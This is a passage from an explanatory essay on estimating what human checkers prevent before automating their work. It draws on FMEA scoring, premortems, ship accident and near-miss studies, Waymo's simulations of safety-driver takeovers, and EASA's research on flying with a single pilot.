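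Deleting a person should help in principle, because it turns every task on that person's list into an omission. But if an analyst deletes the nurse from the antibiotic process, the result, that patients would receive no doses, is too obvious to be much use. The omitted doses in the incident reports happened while nurses were there, perhaps because a patient was away from the ward or the drug had run out. To find failures like these, the analyst would do better to delete whoever notices the gap in the drug chart, such as a pharmacist or the nurse on the next shift, and ask how long the mistake would last. Even this covers only the tasks that appear in the job description.

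Gilmore and Rowbottom propose asking instead, for every step on the map, what ensures that the step happens at all. The facilitators of the What If workshop asked a similar question, "What if the patient list was not obtained", and then asked what would follow. That workshop took a third of the time of the FMEA, though the FMEA team also spent time scoring its risks and discussing causes. The workshop identified almost as many risks, but Potts and colleagues do not report how many were omissions.

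No study appears to have compared deletion directly with an open question such as "what could go wrong?" The fair test described earlier could provide this comparison if the second team answered the open question instead of doing a HAZOP and the researchers counted omissions separately.

Language models can suggest omissions that experts have not listed. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, studied software that plans radiotherapy automatically. Experts had already analysed it twice, listing 68 failures for one type of treatment and later 290 for the whole workflow. A team then prompted four language models for more, and 79 of the models' 190 suggestions were new, relevant and clear. The three that the experts scored as most dangerous all involved checks that nobody performs:

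- A user skips the quality checks, assuming that the software has done them.
- Each member of staff assumes that a colleague is responsible.
- Nobody has the job of checking the outlines that the software draws around tumours and organs.

All three could easily follow when an organisation automates work that people used to check. But the researchers discarded every suggestion already in the earlier analyses, so their results do not show what share of known failures the models would have found. The most dangerous suggestion closely resembled an earlier entry about missing quality checks, but the researchers counted it as new because the cause was different.

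### Scores that hide the value of a check

After listing failures, an FMEA team usually scores each one from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. Shebl and colleagues object that the scores are only rankings, so multiplying them makes no mathematical sense. A frequent minor failure with scores of 3, 8 and 8 gets 192, and so does a rare serious one with scores of 8, 3 and 8. Raising each severity score by one point brings the minor failure to 256 but the serious one only to 216.

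The detection score creates a further problem for the audit because it is low when people are good at catching an error, so the errors they catch best fall to the bottom of the ranking. Gilmore and Rowbottom's team gave treating the wrong patient the maximum severity score. Its risk priority number was only 40, ranking it 31st out of 36 failures, because staff check each patient's identity in two stages and take a scan before treatment.

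The same could happen with the invoice clerk. A fraudulent invoice might score 9 for severity and 2 for probability. If the clerk nearly always notices such invoices, the detection score might be 2, for a total of 36. Without the clerk, the detection score might be 10, for a total of 180. A team that reused an old FMEA to decide what to automate would see only the total of 36, so it should score detection again with the clerk removed.

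Probability scores are also unreliable. The antibiotic teams expected most of the failures they listed to recur at least monthly, while staff who reported similar incidents generally expected them to recur about yearly. It is hard to know which group was closer, because the reporters may not have known about other cases. For invoices, it is usually better to estimate the number and cost of errors directly, as in the earlier calculation, and to give a wide range where nobody has counted them.

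### Imagining that the failure has already happened

Another approach is to ask people to explain a failure as though it had already happened, which psychologists call prospective hindsight. Gary Klein, who helped develop the critical decision method, built it into a planning exercise called the premortem. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly, and each person writes down every reason they can think of. The group then shares the reasons and uses them to improve the plan.

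Klein's 2007 Harvard Business Review article *Performing a project premortem* claims that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". It attributes the finding to a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Collins points out in *The premortem* that this misstates the result. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen, but the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons.

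A longer list of imagined failures helps the audit find more real ones only if some of the additions are real. Suppose removing the clerk would cause 10 types of failure. A team asked an ordinary question lists 10 possibilities, of which five are real, so its recall and precision are both 50%. Prospective hindsight lengthens the list to 13. If all three additions are real, recall rises to 80% and precision to 62%. If none are, recall stays at 50% and precision falls to 38%. The 1989 finding is consistent with either result.

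Most later trials measured confidence. In a 2010 experiment that Collins describes, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons, did. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found a similar effect in *Premortem* among 53 students who assessed a plan for responding to a security breach. Lower confidence could help a team that wrongly believes its list is complete, but it does not show that the team has found the right problems.

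A 2016 trial by Gallop and Bischoff comes closer to measuring correct reasons. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to identify the risks of adding a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used a premortem and others ordinary brainstorming. A panel of senior academics judged the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams listed significantly more risks that the panel considered both creative and plausible.

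Because the scenario came from a real project, the panel could also check the lists against serious problems that the project's planners had failed to foresee, and the premortem teams were better at identifying these. This is the best evidence that prospective hindsight can improve recall, although it comes from one project and about 20 teams. Another limitation is that the teams were looking for flaws in a new plan, which may be easier than noticing the work of someone who has prevented problems for years.

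Premortems can also change what people blame. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 participants predicted sports results or set themselves goals such as improving their health. Compared with imagining success, imagining failure reduced overconfidence but made people more likely to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck. It did not affect whether they took action to improve their results. Managers who imagine a failed automation project might similarly blame fraudsters or the software supplier and overlook their own decision to remove a check.

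The audit starts with a cause, the clerk's absence, and asks what would follow, while a premortem starts with a failure and asks what caused it. A team could combine them by imagining that the clerk left a year ago and that the company has just paid £40,000 to a fraudster. Before any discussion, each person would write down how the invoice got through and what the clerk would have done about it. Asking what the clerk would have done directs attention to the missing check, which should make it harder to blame only the fraudster.

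## Replaying accidents, near misses and takeovers without the human

Analysts can rely less on imagination if they start with real events and work out how each would have gone with nobody there. Researchers have done this with ship accidents, near misses at sea, and moments when a safety driver took control of a self-driving car. Each kind of record leaves out part of what people do to prevent harm, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between the results.

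### A hundred ship accidents without a crew

Supporters of unmanned cargo ships argue that removing the crew would remove the human errors behind most accidents at sea. *Towards the assessment of potential impact of unmanned vessels on maritime transportation* (Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala, 2017) examines this claim using 100 investigation reports from 11 maritime organisations, covering accidents that involved 119 vessels and killed 63 people. The researchers chose accidents from the parts of a voyage most likely to become unmanned. For each one, they asked whether it would have been more or less likely with no crew on board, and whether the consequences would have been better or worse if it had still happened.

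To judge likelihood, they sorted the causes of each accident into 21 categories, from gaps in legislation to crew mistakes, and decided how each category would affect an unmanned ship. They treated hardware faults as more of a risk without a crew, because nobody on board could maintain or adjust the machinery. Bad route planning was less of a risk, because both the ship's computer and staff on shore could check the plan. When an accident had causes with conflicting effects, they went by the immediate cause.

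The researchers used a checklist to judge the consequences. They scored the outcome as worse for an unmanned ship if the crew had done something hard to do from shore, such as inspecting an enclosed space, reconnecting pipes by hand or rescuing people from another vessel. They scored it as milder if the accident had killed or seriously injured someone, or if the crew's presence had limited the response. For example, a crew cannot safely flood a compartment with carbon dioxide to put out a fire while somebody is missing.

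Wróbel and colleagues examined a fire on the container ship *Charlotte Maersk* in July 2010. The crew saw smoke three hours after leaving Port Klang, Malaysia. Investigators concluded that a chemical in one container had probably exploded in the heat. The crew, support ships and a firefighting aircraft needed at least 24 hours to bring the fire under control, and about 160 containers were lost. The crew had stowed the chemical as the rules then allowed, so Wróbel and colleagues judged that the fire would have been just as likely on an unmanned ship. But they expected the damage would have been worse, because the crew had carried hoses around the ship and opened containers to put out small fires inside.

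The table shows the results for all 100 accidents. The last two columns are a count based on the paper's descriptions of each type.

| Type of accident | Cases | Less likely without crew | More likely | Worse outcome | Milder outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 33 | 24 | 2 | 18 | 1 |
| Fire or explosion | 24 | 6 | 7 | 16 | 5 |
| Collision | 19 | 16 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Loss of stability, structure or buoyancy | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
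| Flooding | 9 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Damage to cargo | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 47 | 16 | 51 | 12 |

Wróbel and colleagues conclude that unmanned ships would probably have fewer groundings and collisions but suffer more from accidents such as fires and structural failures. The evidence is much better for fires than for structural failures. The sample contained only two structural failures, and in the wider group that includes them, more accidents would have had milder outcomes without a crew than worse ones.

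The predicted fall in collisions depends heavily on the researchers' assumption that the unmanned ship's systems would handle most conditions properly and detect unexpected situations in good time. They admit this is somewhat idealistic. Many of the collisions happened because the crew kept a poor lookout, so assuming that the replacement keeps a good one eliminates those collisions by definition.

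The checklist for consequences is biased towards finding that the crew helped. One difficult manual task was enough to rate an outcome as worse without the crew, while a milder rating generally required a death, a serious injury or a crew member in the way. The researchers acknowledge this imbalance. They also considered only about 30% of their results straightforward and rated 10% as highly uncertain. The two ratings also cover different kinds of harm, since many of the worse outcomes would have meant more damage to the ship and cargo, while several of the milder ones would have spared lives.

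Hoem, Fjørtoft and Rødseth (2019), in *Addressing the Accidental Risks of Maritime Transportation*, criticise the ratings as subjective and object that the study imagined a present-day ship with its crew moved ashore. They also distinguish between accidents that happen today, accidents that crews avert, and accidents that automation would newly cause. Accident reports cover only the first kind, so replaying them can remove accidents from the total but cannot add any that the crew prevented.

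Replaying accidents can also miss a major benefit of removing people. According to Hoem and colleagues, 43% of the 683 deaths at sea that European authorities recorded between 2012 and 2017 resulted from occupational accidents such as falls, rather than from an accident to the ship. A ship with nobody on board would avoid those deaths, although some of the people who maintain it in port would still be at risk.

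### Near misses that crews reported

Wróbel and colleagues looked for public data on how often crews had prevented accidents, but found none. Ships have to report near misses to the company that runs them, and companies seldom publish the reports. *Autonomous Ships from the Perspective of Operation and Maintenance* (Eriksen, 2021) analyses 7,205 of these reports, which one company shared on condition of anonymity. They came from 28 cargo ships over a combined 127 years of operation.

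Most of the reports were of little use for this purpose. Many described missing protective equipment, which does no harm until something else goes wrong, or hazards that could have injured only one person. Eriksen kept the 481 reports (6.7%) of events that could plausibly have become a serious marine accident if nobody had stopped them. In an article for Hansa, a shipping magazine, he puts the rate at about four such events per ship per year.

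He then imagined each event on a ship that had the same machinery but sailed without a crew in the open sea. In port and in narrow or crowded waters, people would be on board or would control or continuously monitor the ship from shore. For each event, he judged whether the unmanned ship would have been more, equally or less able to stop it. He added a category for faults that staff on shore could contain, for example by shutting down a leaking system, but could not repair until someone boarded the ship. "Contact" in the table covers collisions, groundings and striking other objects.

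| | Fire | Flooding | Contact | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 481 near misses | 40% | 36% | 24% | 100% |
| Discovered by a person | 94% | 77% | 91% | 87% |
| Unmanned ship equally able to stop it | 2% | 0% | 97% | 27% |
| Shore staff could contain but not repair it | 49% | 56% | 3% | 39% |
| Unmanned ship less able to stop it | 49% | 43% | 1% | 33% |

People on board discovered 87% of the near misses. Eriksen expects that existing alarms would eventually have detected many of the fires and floods without them, but with less time left to act. This delay matters most for fire, because a crew member can notice oily rags near a hot pipe, while a smoke detector can only respond once something is burning.

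The last three rows leave out 65 near misses involving equipment such as toasters and tumble dryers, which an unmanned ship would not need. Like the invoice clerk's own typing mistakes, these hazards disappear along with the person. Of the remaining 416 events, the unmanned ship would have been less able to stop about 137, or slightly more than one per ship per year. Another safeguard might have stopped them, so the number that would have become accidents is unknown.

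Eriksen made these judgments alone, from descriptions that averaged 29 words. He knew one of the ships well and assumed that the others were similar. He found no event that the unmanned ship would have been better able to stop, and says one is hard to imagine, because a crew can do everything a remote operator can and more. Five of the fires that Wróbel and colleagues studied suggest otherwise. In these fires, crew members had died or could not be found at a critical moment, which delayed the release of carbon dioxide. A remote operator could have released it at once.

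The reports are also selective. Eriksen notes that crews may fear blame, may report trivial matters to meet a monthly quota, and sometimes use the system to chase a spare part the company has not sent. Officers and captains who answered a survey for *Analysis of near miss events onboard ships* believed that many seafarers do not report every near miss.

### Why accident and near-miss files point different ways

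Accident files contain the errors and equipment faults that crews did not stop, while near-miss files contain some of those they did. If crews are better at stopping equipment faults than their own mistakes, their mistakes will make up a larger share of accidents than of near misses.

Suppose a fleet experiences 1,000 dangerous events. Crew mistakes cause 400 of them, and equipment faults or outside forces cause the other 600. The crews stop 90% of the events they cause and 96.5% of the rest.

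| Cause | All events | Near misses | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew mistake | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| Something else | 600 | 579 | 21 |
| Share due to crew mistakes | 40% | 38% | 66% |

Those catch rates are invented, but the shares in the bottom row are close to the real ones. Eriksen attributed 38% of the near misses to human error on board, while the European Maritime Safety Agency found human action in 65.8% of the accidents it analysed in 2018.

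Of the 61 accidents, 40 were due to the crew. Removing the crew would leave 21 only if the automated ship stopped the other 600 events as reliably as the crew did. An analyst who had only the accident file might expect 21 regardless. If the ship stopped 90% of those events, there would be 60 accidents, almost as many as before. If it stopped 80%, there would be 120, about twice as many as before.

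Selection probably explains only part of the gap between 38% and 66%. Eriksen considered only the immediate cause of each event, whereas the agency also counted human actions that contributed indirectly. Seafarers may also be more willing to report a broken pump than a colleague's mistake.

Part of the contrast comes from different assumptions about where the ship would sail itself. Most of the collisions and groundings that Wróbel and colleagues studied happened in coastal waters, where they generally assumed that the ship would be sailing itself. Eriksen assumed that people would control or closely watch the ship in narrow or busy waters. Only 8% of the contact near misses he studied happened in the open sea, so removing the crew there made little difference to them. The two studies could therefore have reached different conclusions about collisions even from the same events.

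The two studies largely agree about fires and floods. Wróbel and colleagues expected worse outcomes without a crew in 22 of 33 fire and flooding accidents, and Eriksen judged that an unmanned ship would be less able than a crewed one to stop almost half of his fire and flooding near misses. Their agreement is reassuring because they used different records, although both relied on judgment and imagined ships much like those in service.

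Real unmanned ships will eventually provide better evidence. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026) reported in March that several autonomous ferries would enter service in Norway, the first that autumn. Their record may be weak evidence about large cargo ships, because a ferry is seldom far from help. The same article describes seafarers who want people to stay on board to deal with unforeseen events. Their experience gives this view weight, although they also have jobs to protect.

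### Simulating what the car would have done

Companies that test self-driving cars have a more complete record. The software controls the car while a trained safety driver watches and takes over if necessary. The car records every takeover, along with the position and speed of everything nearby. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) uses such records to estimate what would have happened if the safety drivers had not intervened. Its authors worked for Waymo, a driverless taxi company.

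The data covered 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with safety drivers around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019. The paper also included 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel, from January 2019 to September 2020. Waymo replayed each takeover in up to four steps:

1. Engineers give the simulation the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, together with what its sensors recorded. They run the version of the software that was in the car that day, and the simulation predicts where the car would have gone over the next few seconds.
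2. They compare this path with the paths that other road users really took. If the car would never have occupied the same space as anyone else, the replay ends with no contact.
3. If the paths do overlap, they replace the other person's recorded movement with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a crash. The model allows for reaction time and for the physical limits of braking and steering.
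4. If the two still touch, they estimate the severity from the speed and angle of the impact and from what the car hit.

The third step prevents many false alarms. In the paper's example, a car slows for a pedestrian standing near a crossing. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian does not intend to cross, takes over and keeps going. If the software had remained in control, the car would have slowed, and a simulation that used the real path of the vehicle behind would show that vehicle hitting the back of Waymo's car. But the driver behind would probably have braked.

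In Waymo's simulation, more than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact. Waymo reported 29 simulated contacts, which implies at least 29,000 takeovers, many of them presumably routine. Counting takeovers would therefore have exaggerated the safety drivers' contribution about a thousandfold. NASA counted pilots' interventions without replaying them in this way.

Waymo listed 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. The cars really touched something 20 times, including two cases that Schwall and colleagues listed as simulated because the simulation showed that the impact would have been worse without the safety driver. Safety drivers therefore prevented 27 contacts and softened two. One of the actual contacts happened with nobody at the wheel, so a safety driver had a chance to prevent only 46. On the simulation's assumptions, they prevented 27 of these, or 59%. Dividing 29 by 47 gives 62%, which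 is slightly too high because it counts the two softened contacts as prevented.

The table shows which kinds of contact they prevented or softened.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touches the car | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Safety drivers did little to prevent rear-end contacts, in which another vehicle usually ran into the back of Waymo's car. They helped far more when another vehicle crossed or turned in front of them. In four of the simulated collisions, Waymo's car was slowing to turn right with its indicator on when another driver tried to pass it on the right. Each time, the safety driver took over, but in the simulation the car turned into the other vehicle's path. This detail is more useful for an audit than the total,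 because an engineer can teach the software to expect a driver who passes on the wrong side.

None of the contacts was likely to cause severe injuries. Of the 17 that had at least a 10% chance of causing some injury, 13 were simulated. This suggests that safety drivers prevented some contacts that could have injured someone, though the numbers are small.

### What the simulation assumes about other people

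The results depend on how other road users would have reacted, which nobody can know for certain. Waymo's model produces one response to each situation, but real drivers differ in how quickly they notice danger. A driver looking at a phone might have hit a car that the model's driver avoids.

Sometimes the researchers had to judge a person's state of mind. In the only head-on case, a vehicle was travelling the wrong way late at night. The simulated Waymo car braked to a stop, and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph. The researchers assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or exhausted and would not have tried to avoid the crash. If the other driver had swerved out of the way, there would have been no crash for the safety driver to prevent.

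The procedure could also miss some collisions. It uses the model of human reactions only when the recorded path of the other vehicle overlaps with the simulated path of Waymo's car. Suppose a safety driver brakes to let someone pull out of a side road, and the other driver responds by accelerating out of the way. If the car had not braked, the other driver might have hesitated in the middle of the road. But the replay would keep the recorded quick exit, and if the paths did not overlap, it would end without counting the safety driver's braking as having prevented a collision.

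Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated collisions might not have happened in reality and that some harmless replays might have ended in a crash. They suggest giving each outcome a probability, which would be more informative than a count of 29. They also warn against treating the safety drivers as typical motorists. Waymo selected people with good driving records, trained them and monitored them for drowsiness, and their only task was to watch the road and the software.

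### Comparison with Waymo's driverless record

With safety drivers on board, Waymo's cars had 19 actual contacts in 6.1 million miles, or about 3.1 per million. The simulation predicts that without the drivers there would have been 46, or about 7.5 per million. Waymo did remove the drivers, so it might be possible to check this prediction.

The 65,000 driverless miles in the paper are far too few to show whether driverless cars had 7.5 contacts per million miles or still 3.1. They included one contact, when another vehicle ran into the back of Waymo's car. The chance of at least one contact in that distance would be about 39% at the higher rate and 18% at the lower, so one contact is weak evidence for either. Two million miles would have been much more informative, with about 15 contacts expected at the higher rate and 6 at the lower.

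Waymo has since driven much further, reaching 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, according to its online safety dashboard. In September, Waymo (2026) estimated that its cars had prevented 841 injury-causing crashes. The 82% reduction in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) is the company's comparison with human drivers. Together, the 841 and 82% figures imply that average human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes over the same distance and that Waymo's cars had about 185, or 0.68 per million miles.

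Waymo's figures are even better for the most serious crashes. In June, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over 220 million miles. An independent study using different data also found a large reduction. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

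This is strong evidence that removing the driver has made these journeys safer, but it does not show that the simulation was wrong about the safety drivers. The later studies compare the software with average motorists, while the simulation compares the software alone with the same software supervised by a trained observer. A driverless car could be much safer than a typical driver and still have more collisions than it would under supervision.

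The definitions also differ. The 2020 paper counted every touch, including a pedestrian walking into a parked car, whereas the later figures cover more serious events. The closest match to those events is the 16 contacts from the safety-driver miles that had at least a 10% chance of injuring someone. Depending on how far above 10% the true chances were, they amount to about 0.3 to 2.6 injury crashes per million miles. The later rate of 0.68 falls within that range, but so would rates several times higher, so the agreement is weak evidence that the simulation was accurate.

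Even with identical definitions, Waymo's later record could not cleanly test the prediction, because the software has changed. Waymo used the 2019 software in its replays because engineers had already used the takeovers it was studying to improve newer versions. They add each takeover to a library of test scenarios and use the simulated failures to improve the software. If they changed it to handle drivers who pass on the right, those collisions would stop because engineers had acted on the prediction.

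The routes have changed too. The 2020 prediction covered one area around Phoenix, on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph, and excluded heavy rain and dust storms. By June 2026, Phoenix accounted for about a third of the driverless miles, and the rest were in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Location appears to matter, since Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception to the favourable overall result.

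A clean test would have required Waymo to run the same version of the software on the same routes in the same months, with safety drivers in only some of the cars, and to count contacts the same way in both groups. The test would have exposed passengers and other road users to a risk that the company's own simulation predicted, so Waymo understandably improved the software instead.

### Prevention that leaves nothing to replay

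An analyst can replay only what was recorded. Accident reports describe what crews did after trouble began, but leave out the voyages on which they prevented it. Near-miss reports include some of those voyages, if someone noticed the danger and chose to report it. Eriksen points out that a ship may come close to a major accident without anyone realising it. Waymo's cars log takeovers automatically, so the records don't depend on people's willingness to report, but they still leave out any danger that didn't lead to a takeover.

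Much prevention happens before there is any event to record. An engineer who replaces a worn seal in port prevents a leak that would have appeared in the near-miss file. A captain who delays departure because of the weather may prevent a grounding, and the only record might be a late arrival. An analyst who studied that captain's ship would find few near misses and could conclude that the captain contributed little. A less careful captain who repeatedly got into trouble and recovered would appear more valuable.

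This omission is probably smaller for Waymo's safety drivers than for ships' crews. Safety drivers did not plan the route or steer while the software was in control, so they had fewer ways to prevent trouble without taking over. They may still have influenced events in ways the records don't show, for example if pedestrians behaved differently on seeing someone in the driver's seat. A crew that maintains the ship, plans the voyage and keeps watch for weeks has far more such opportunities. Databases of AI agent incidents similarly omit most failures that someone quietly prevented.

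An auditor could take every invoice the clerk held in the past year, give the proposed software the information available at the time, and see which ones it would have paid. This should be more reliable than simulating traffic, because an invoice stays the same no matter who reads it. The auditor should withhold anything the supplier sent after the clerk's telephone call, since the supplier might not have sent it without the call.

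The replay would still miss what the clerk does before an invoice arrives. Suppose the clerk regularly reminds buyers to close old purchase orders, and this prevents 30 wrong invoices a month. The clerk's 80 hidden catches don't include those 30, because the invoices were never sent. Without the clerk, the company would receive 230 wrong invoices a month instead of 200. If the software performed only the documented check, which catches half, 115 wrong payments would go out each month, rather than the 100 predicted by a perfect replay of the clerk's past catches. To find the other 15, the auditor would have to ask the buyers what the clerk reminds them to do.

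## How the result depends on what replaces the human

Even a complete list of what the clerk does would describe only the old process. The new process will have its own ways of failing, which depend on what the company replaces the clerk with. For example, one of the machines considered earlier misread 25 correct invoices a month. The remaining colleagues will also have different work.

### The argument against substitution

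Designers have long divided work between people and machines by listing what each does better. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), this approach dates to the psychologist Paul Fitts in 1951 and later became known as MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at"). For invoices, a designer using such a list might give the arithmetic to software and the suspicious emails to the clerk.

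Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that these lists cannot help people and automation work together. Anyone who relies on one treats automation as substitution, assuming that a machine can take over a task without changing the rest of the work. Dekker and Woods think the effects are qualitative, because automation transforms people's work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines.

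The audit has the same weakness if the analyst removes the clerk and keeps everything else the same. How much this matters depends on where the errors come from. A supplier who sends duplicate invoices by accident will probably keep sending them, so the prediction that somebody must catch them should be accurate. But a fraudster who learns which invoices the software pays automatically may send more of them, and the clerk's past catches are a poor guide to changes like this.

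Prediction is also difficult because nobody is doing the new work yet. An analyst can interview the clerk, watch them work and replay their decisions, but can't do any of this with the future supervisor of software the company hasn't bought. The best alternative is to put people in a mock-up of the new system. But the mock-up has to include the features that matter, and designers may not have settled those when the company makes its decision.

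### Harder work for the people who remain

Automation often leaves people with the most difficult parts of a job. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) observes that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. These tasks are usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

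Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that rarely changed. An alarm helps, but somebody has to notice if it stops working. Making the operator keep a log may not help, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, a person cannot check each decision in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

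Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring an industrial process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Someone who has only monitored for a long time may perform like the beginner, and will usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong. They also don't know what the process has been doing recently. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for this.

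Suppose the company keeps the clerk to review only the invoices that its software finds unusual. The documented check misses 100 wrong invoices a month, and the software sends 60 of them to the clerk. The other 40 are paid. If the clerk still catches 80% of the 60, another 12 are paid, for a total of 52. If the clerk catches only 60%, being less familiar with how each supplier normally writes, another 24 are paid, for a total of 64. An audit of the old process would measure the 80% rate but wouldn't show that it might fall.

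A short trial could also miss the decline. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. She recommended regular hands-on work or simulator practice. She added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they give people the least practice. The company could ask the clerk to process a random sample of invoices by hand each week.

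Some recent evidence supports her concern about skills. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports how 42 cancer-treatment staff experienced the first year of using an AI tool that drafts radiotherapy plans. Planning became 15% faster, but after some months one specialist said, "My intuition is rusting", and admitted to approving plans too quickly. The evidence comes from interviews, workshops and sessions in which staff thought aloud, so it shows that experts felt their judgment slipping but not how much worse they would have performed without the tool.

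### Two proposals for flying with one pilot

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, commissioned research into whether airlines could safely operate large aircraft with fewer pilots. The researchers reported in June 2025 on two concepts:

- In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs), one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. This would let airlines put fewer pilots on long-haul flights.
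- In single-pilot operations (SiPOs), one pilot flies the aircraft from take-off to landing, with no second pilot in the cockpit.

The first concept extends the "controlled rest" that airlines already use, in which one pilot may rest for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover, while the other flies. Under the proposal, a pilot would be alone for two to two and a half hours.

In *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Zon and Roelen (2025) started from a description of how two pilots handle a flight. They then considered how each of 25 situations, including routine radio calls, a fuel leak and a hijacking, would change with one pilot at the controls. They also used a survey of pilots, earlier research, interviews with industry, and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators.

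Much of this was close to counterfactual removal. Part of a second pilot's job is to notice when the first is unwell or falling asleep. The signs include closing eyes, sweating, changes in skin colour and commands that make no sense, and the second pilot can also ask questions. In a 1971 simulation cited by the researchers, crew members took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Zon and Roelen found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation.

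Accident data show how much a second pilot can matter. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US figures for 1980 to 1989. On charter and similar flights, 32 cases of pilot incapacitation led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. In all 51 cases on scheduled airline flights, the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. This comparison probably overstates the danger of flying a modern airliner with one pilot, because modern airliners have far better automation than small charter aircraft of the 1980s. The charter figures may also leave out milder cases that ended safely, because they come from accident records.

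The second pilot also checks the first pilot's decisions. In one simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The crew corrected the choice only after the resting pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. Software could check some predictable tasks, but Zon and Roelen found no technology or procedure that fully replaced this cross-checking.

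### Hazards that subtraction would miss

Other hazards arise from the new arrangement, in which the second pilot is asleep nearby and may have to return. The researchers did not sort the hazards by how they found them, so the division in the table is a matter of judgment.

| Subject | What subtracting the second pilot shows | What examining the new arrangement adds |
|---|---|---|
| Incapacitation | Nobody sees that the pilot is ill or drowsy | A monitoring device may miss subtle signs or raise false alarms |
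| Cross-checking | Nobody questions a wrong decision | The returning pilot has to catch up before being able to check anything |
| Fatigue | Nobody is there to talk to | The pilot may be alone for two and a half hours |
| Toilet breaks | Nobody can take the controls | A colleague who takes over may have only just woken up |
| Sleep inertia | Nothing | The woken pilot may think poorly for up to 35 minutes |
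| Handover | Nothing | A rushed or incomplete briefing can mislead the returning pilot |
| Loss of cabin pressure | Nobody shares the work | The sleeping pilot may have only 15 seconds to wake up and put on a mask |

EASA lists five main concerns: incapacitation, fatigue, cross-checking, toilet breaks and sleep inertia, which is the grogginess that follows waking. Imagining the flight without the second pilot would clearly reveal incapacitation and cross-checking. It would partly reveal fatigue and toilet breaks, but not how serious they become when one pilot is alone for a long period. It would not reveal sleep inertia, because it treats the second pilot as absent and leaves out what happens when a resting pilot wakes.

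The simulators helped with questions the researchers could not settle by reasoning. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. In the A350 trials, most participants found it hard to follow a rule that kept the newly woken pilot out of the work for a fixed time. Some thought the rule unrealistic, especially if the person waking up was the captain. The trials showed that the designers' procedure differed from what pilots would do, years before any airline could use it.

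The evidence about sleep inertia was less clear. Crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest period. However, few crews took part, and the pilot who had been resting was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, so the experiment didn't test what would happen if the fire itself woke the pilot. Crews did report difficulty working as a team again after an interrupted rest.

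EASA concluded that, with current cockpits and within the limits of the research, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot during the cruise was as safe as two. This is a weaker conclusion than finding that one pilot was more dangerous. No airline has yet flown this way, so the conclusion also can't show how many of the hazards the researchers anticipated.

### The manufacturers' case for better cockpits

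Manufacturers argue that modern aircraft are already automated enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of the cruise, and that new equipment, procedures and training can make up for the absent second pilot. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck list Airbus's design aims, which include detecting drowsiness, reducing workload, giving the pilot more help with system failures and allowing a safe toilet break.

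Some aircraft can already descend automatically after losing cabin pressure, or land themselves if the pilot cannot. A machine may perform some of these tasks more reliably than a second pilot, especially when there are only seconds to act. Two-pilot crews are imperfect too, since many pilots in the survey said they had fallen asleep or seen a colleague do so. Planned sleep could leave pilots better rested, but the research could not establish this.

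Regulators already allow one pilot to fly some small jets, but this is weaker support. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck point out that regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because an accident would kill fewer people.

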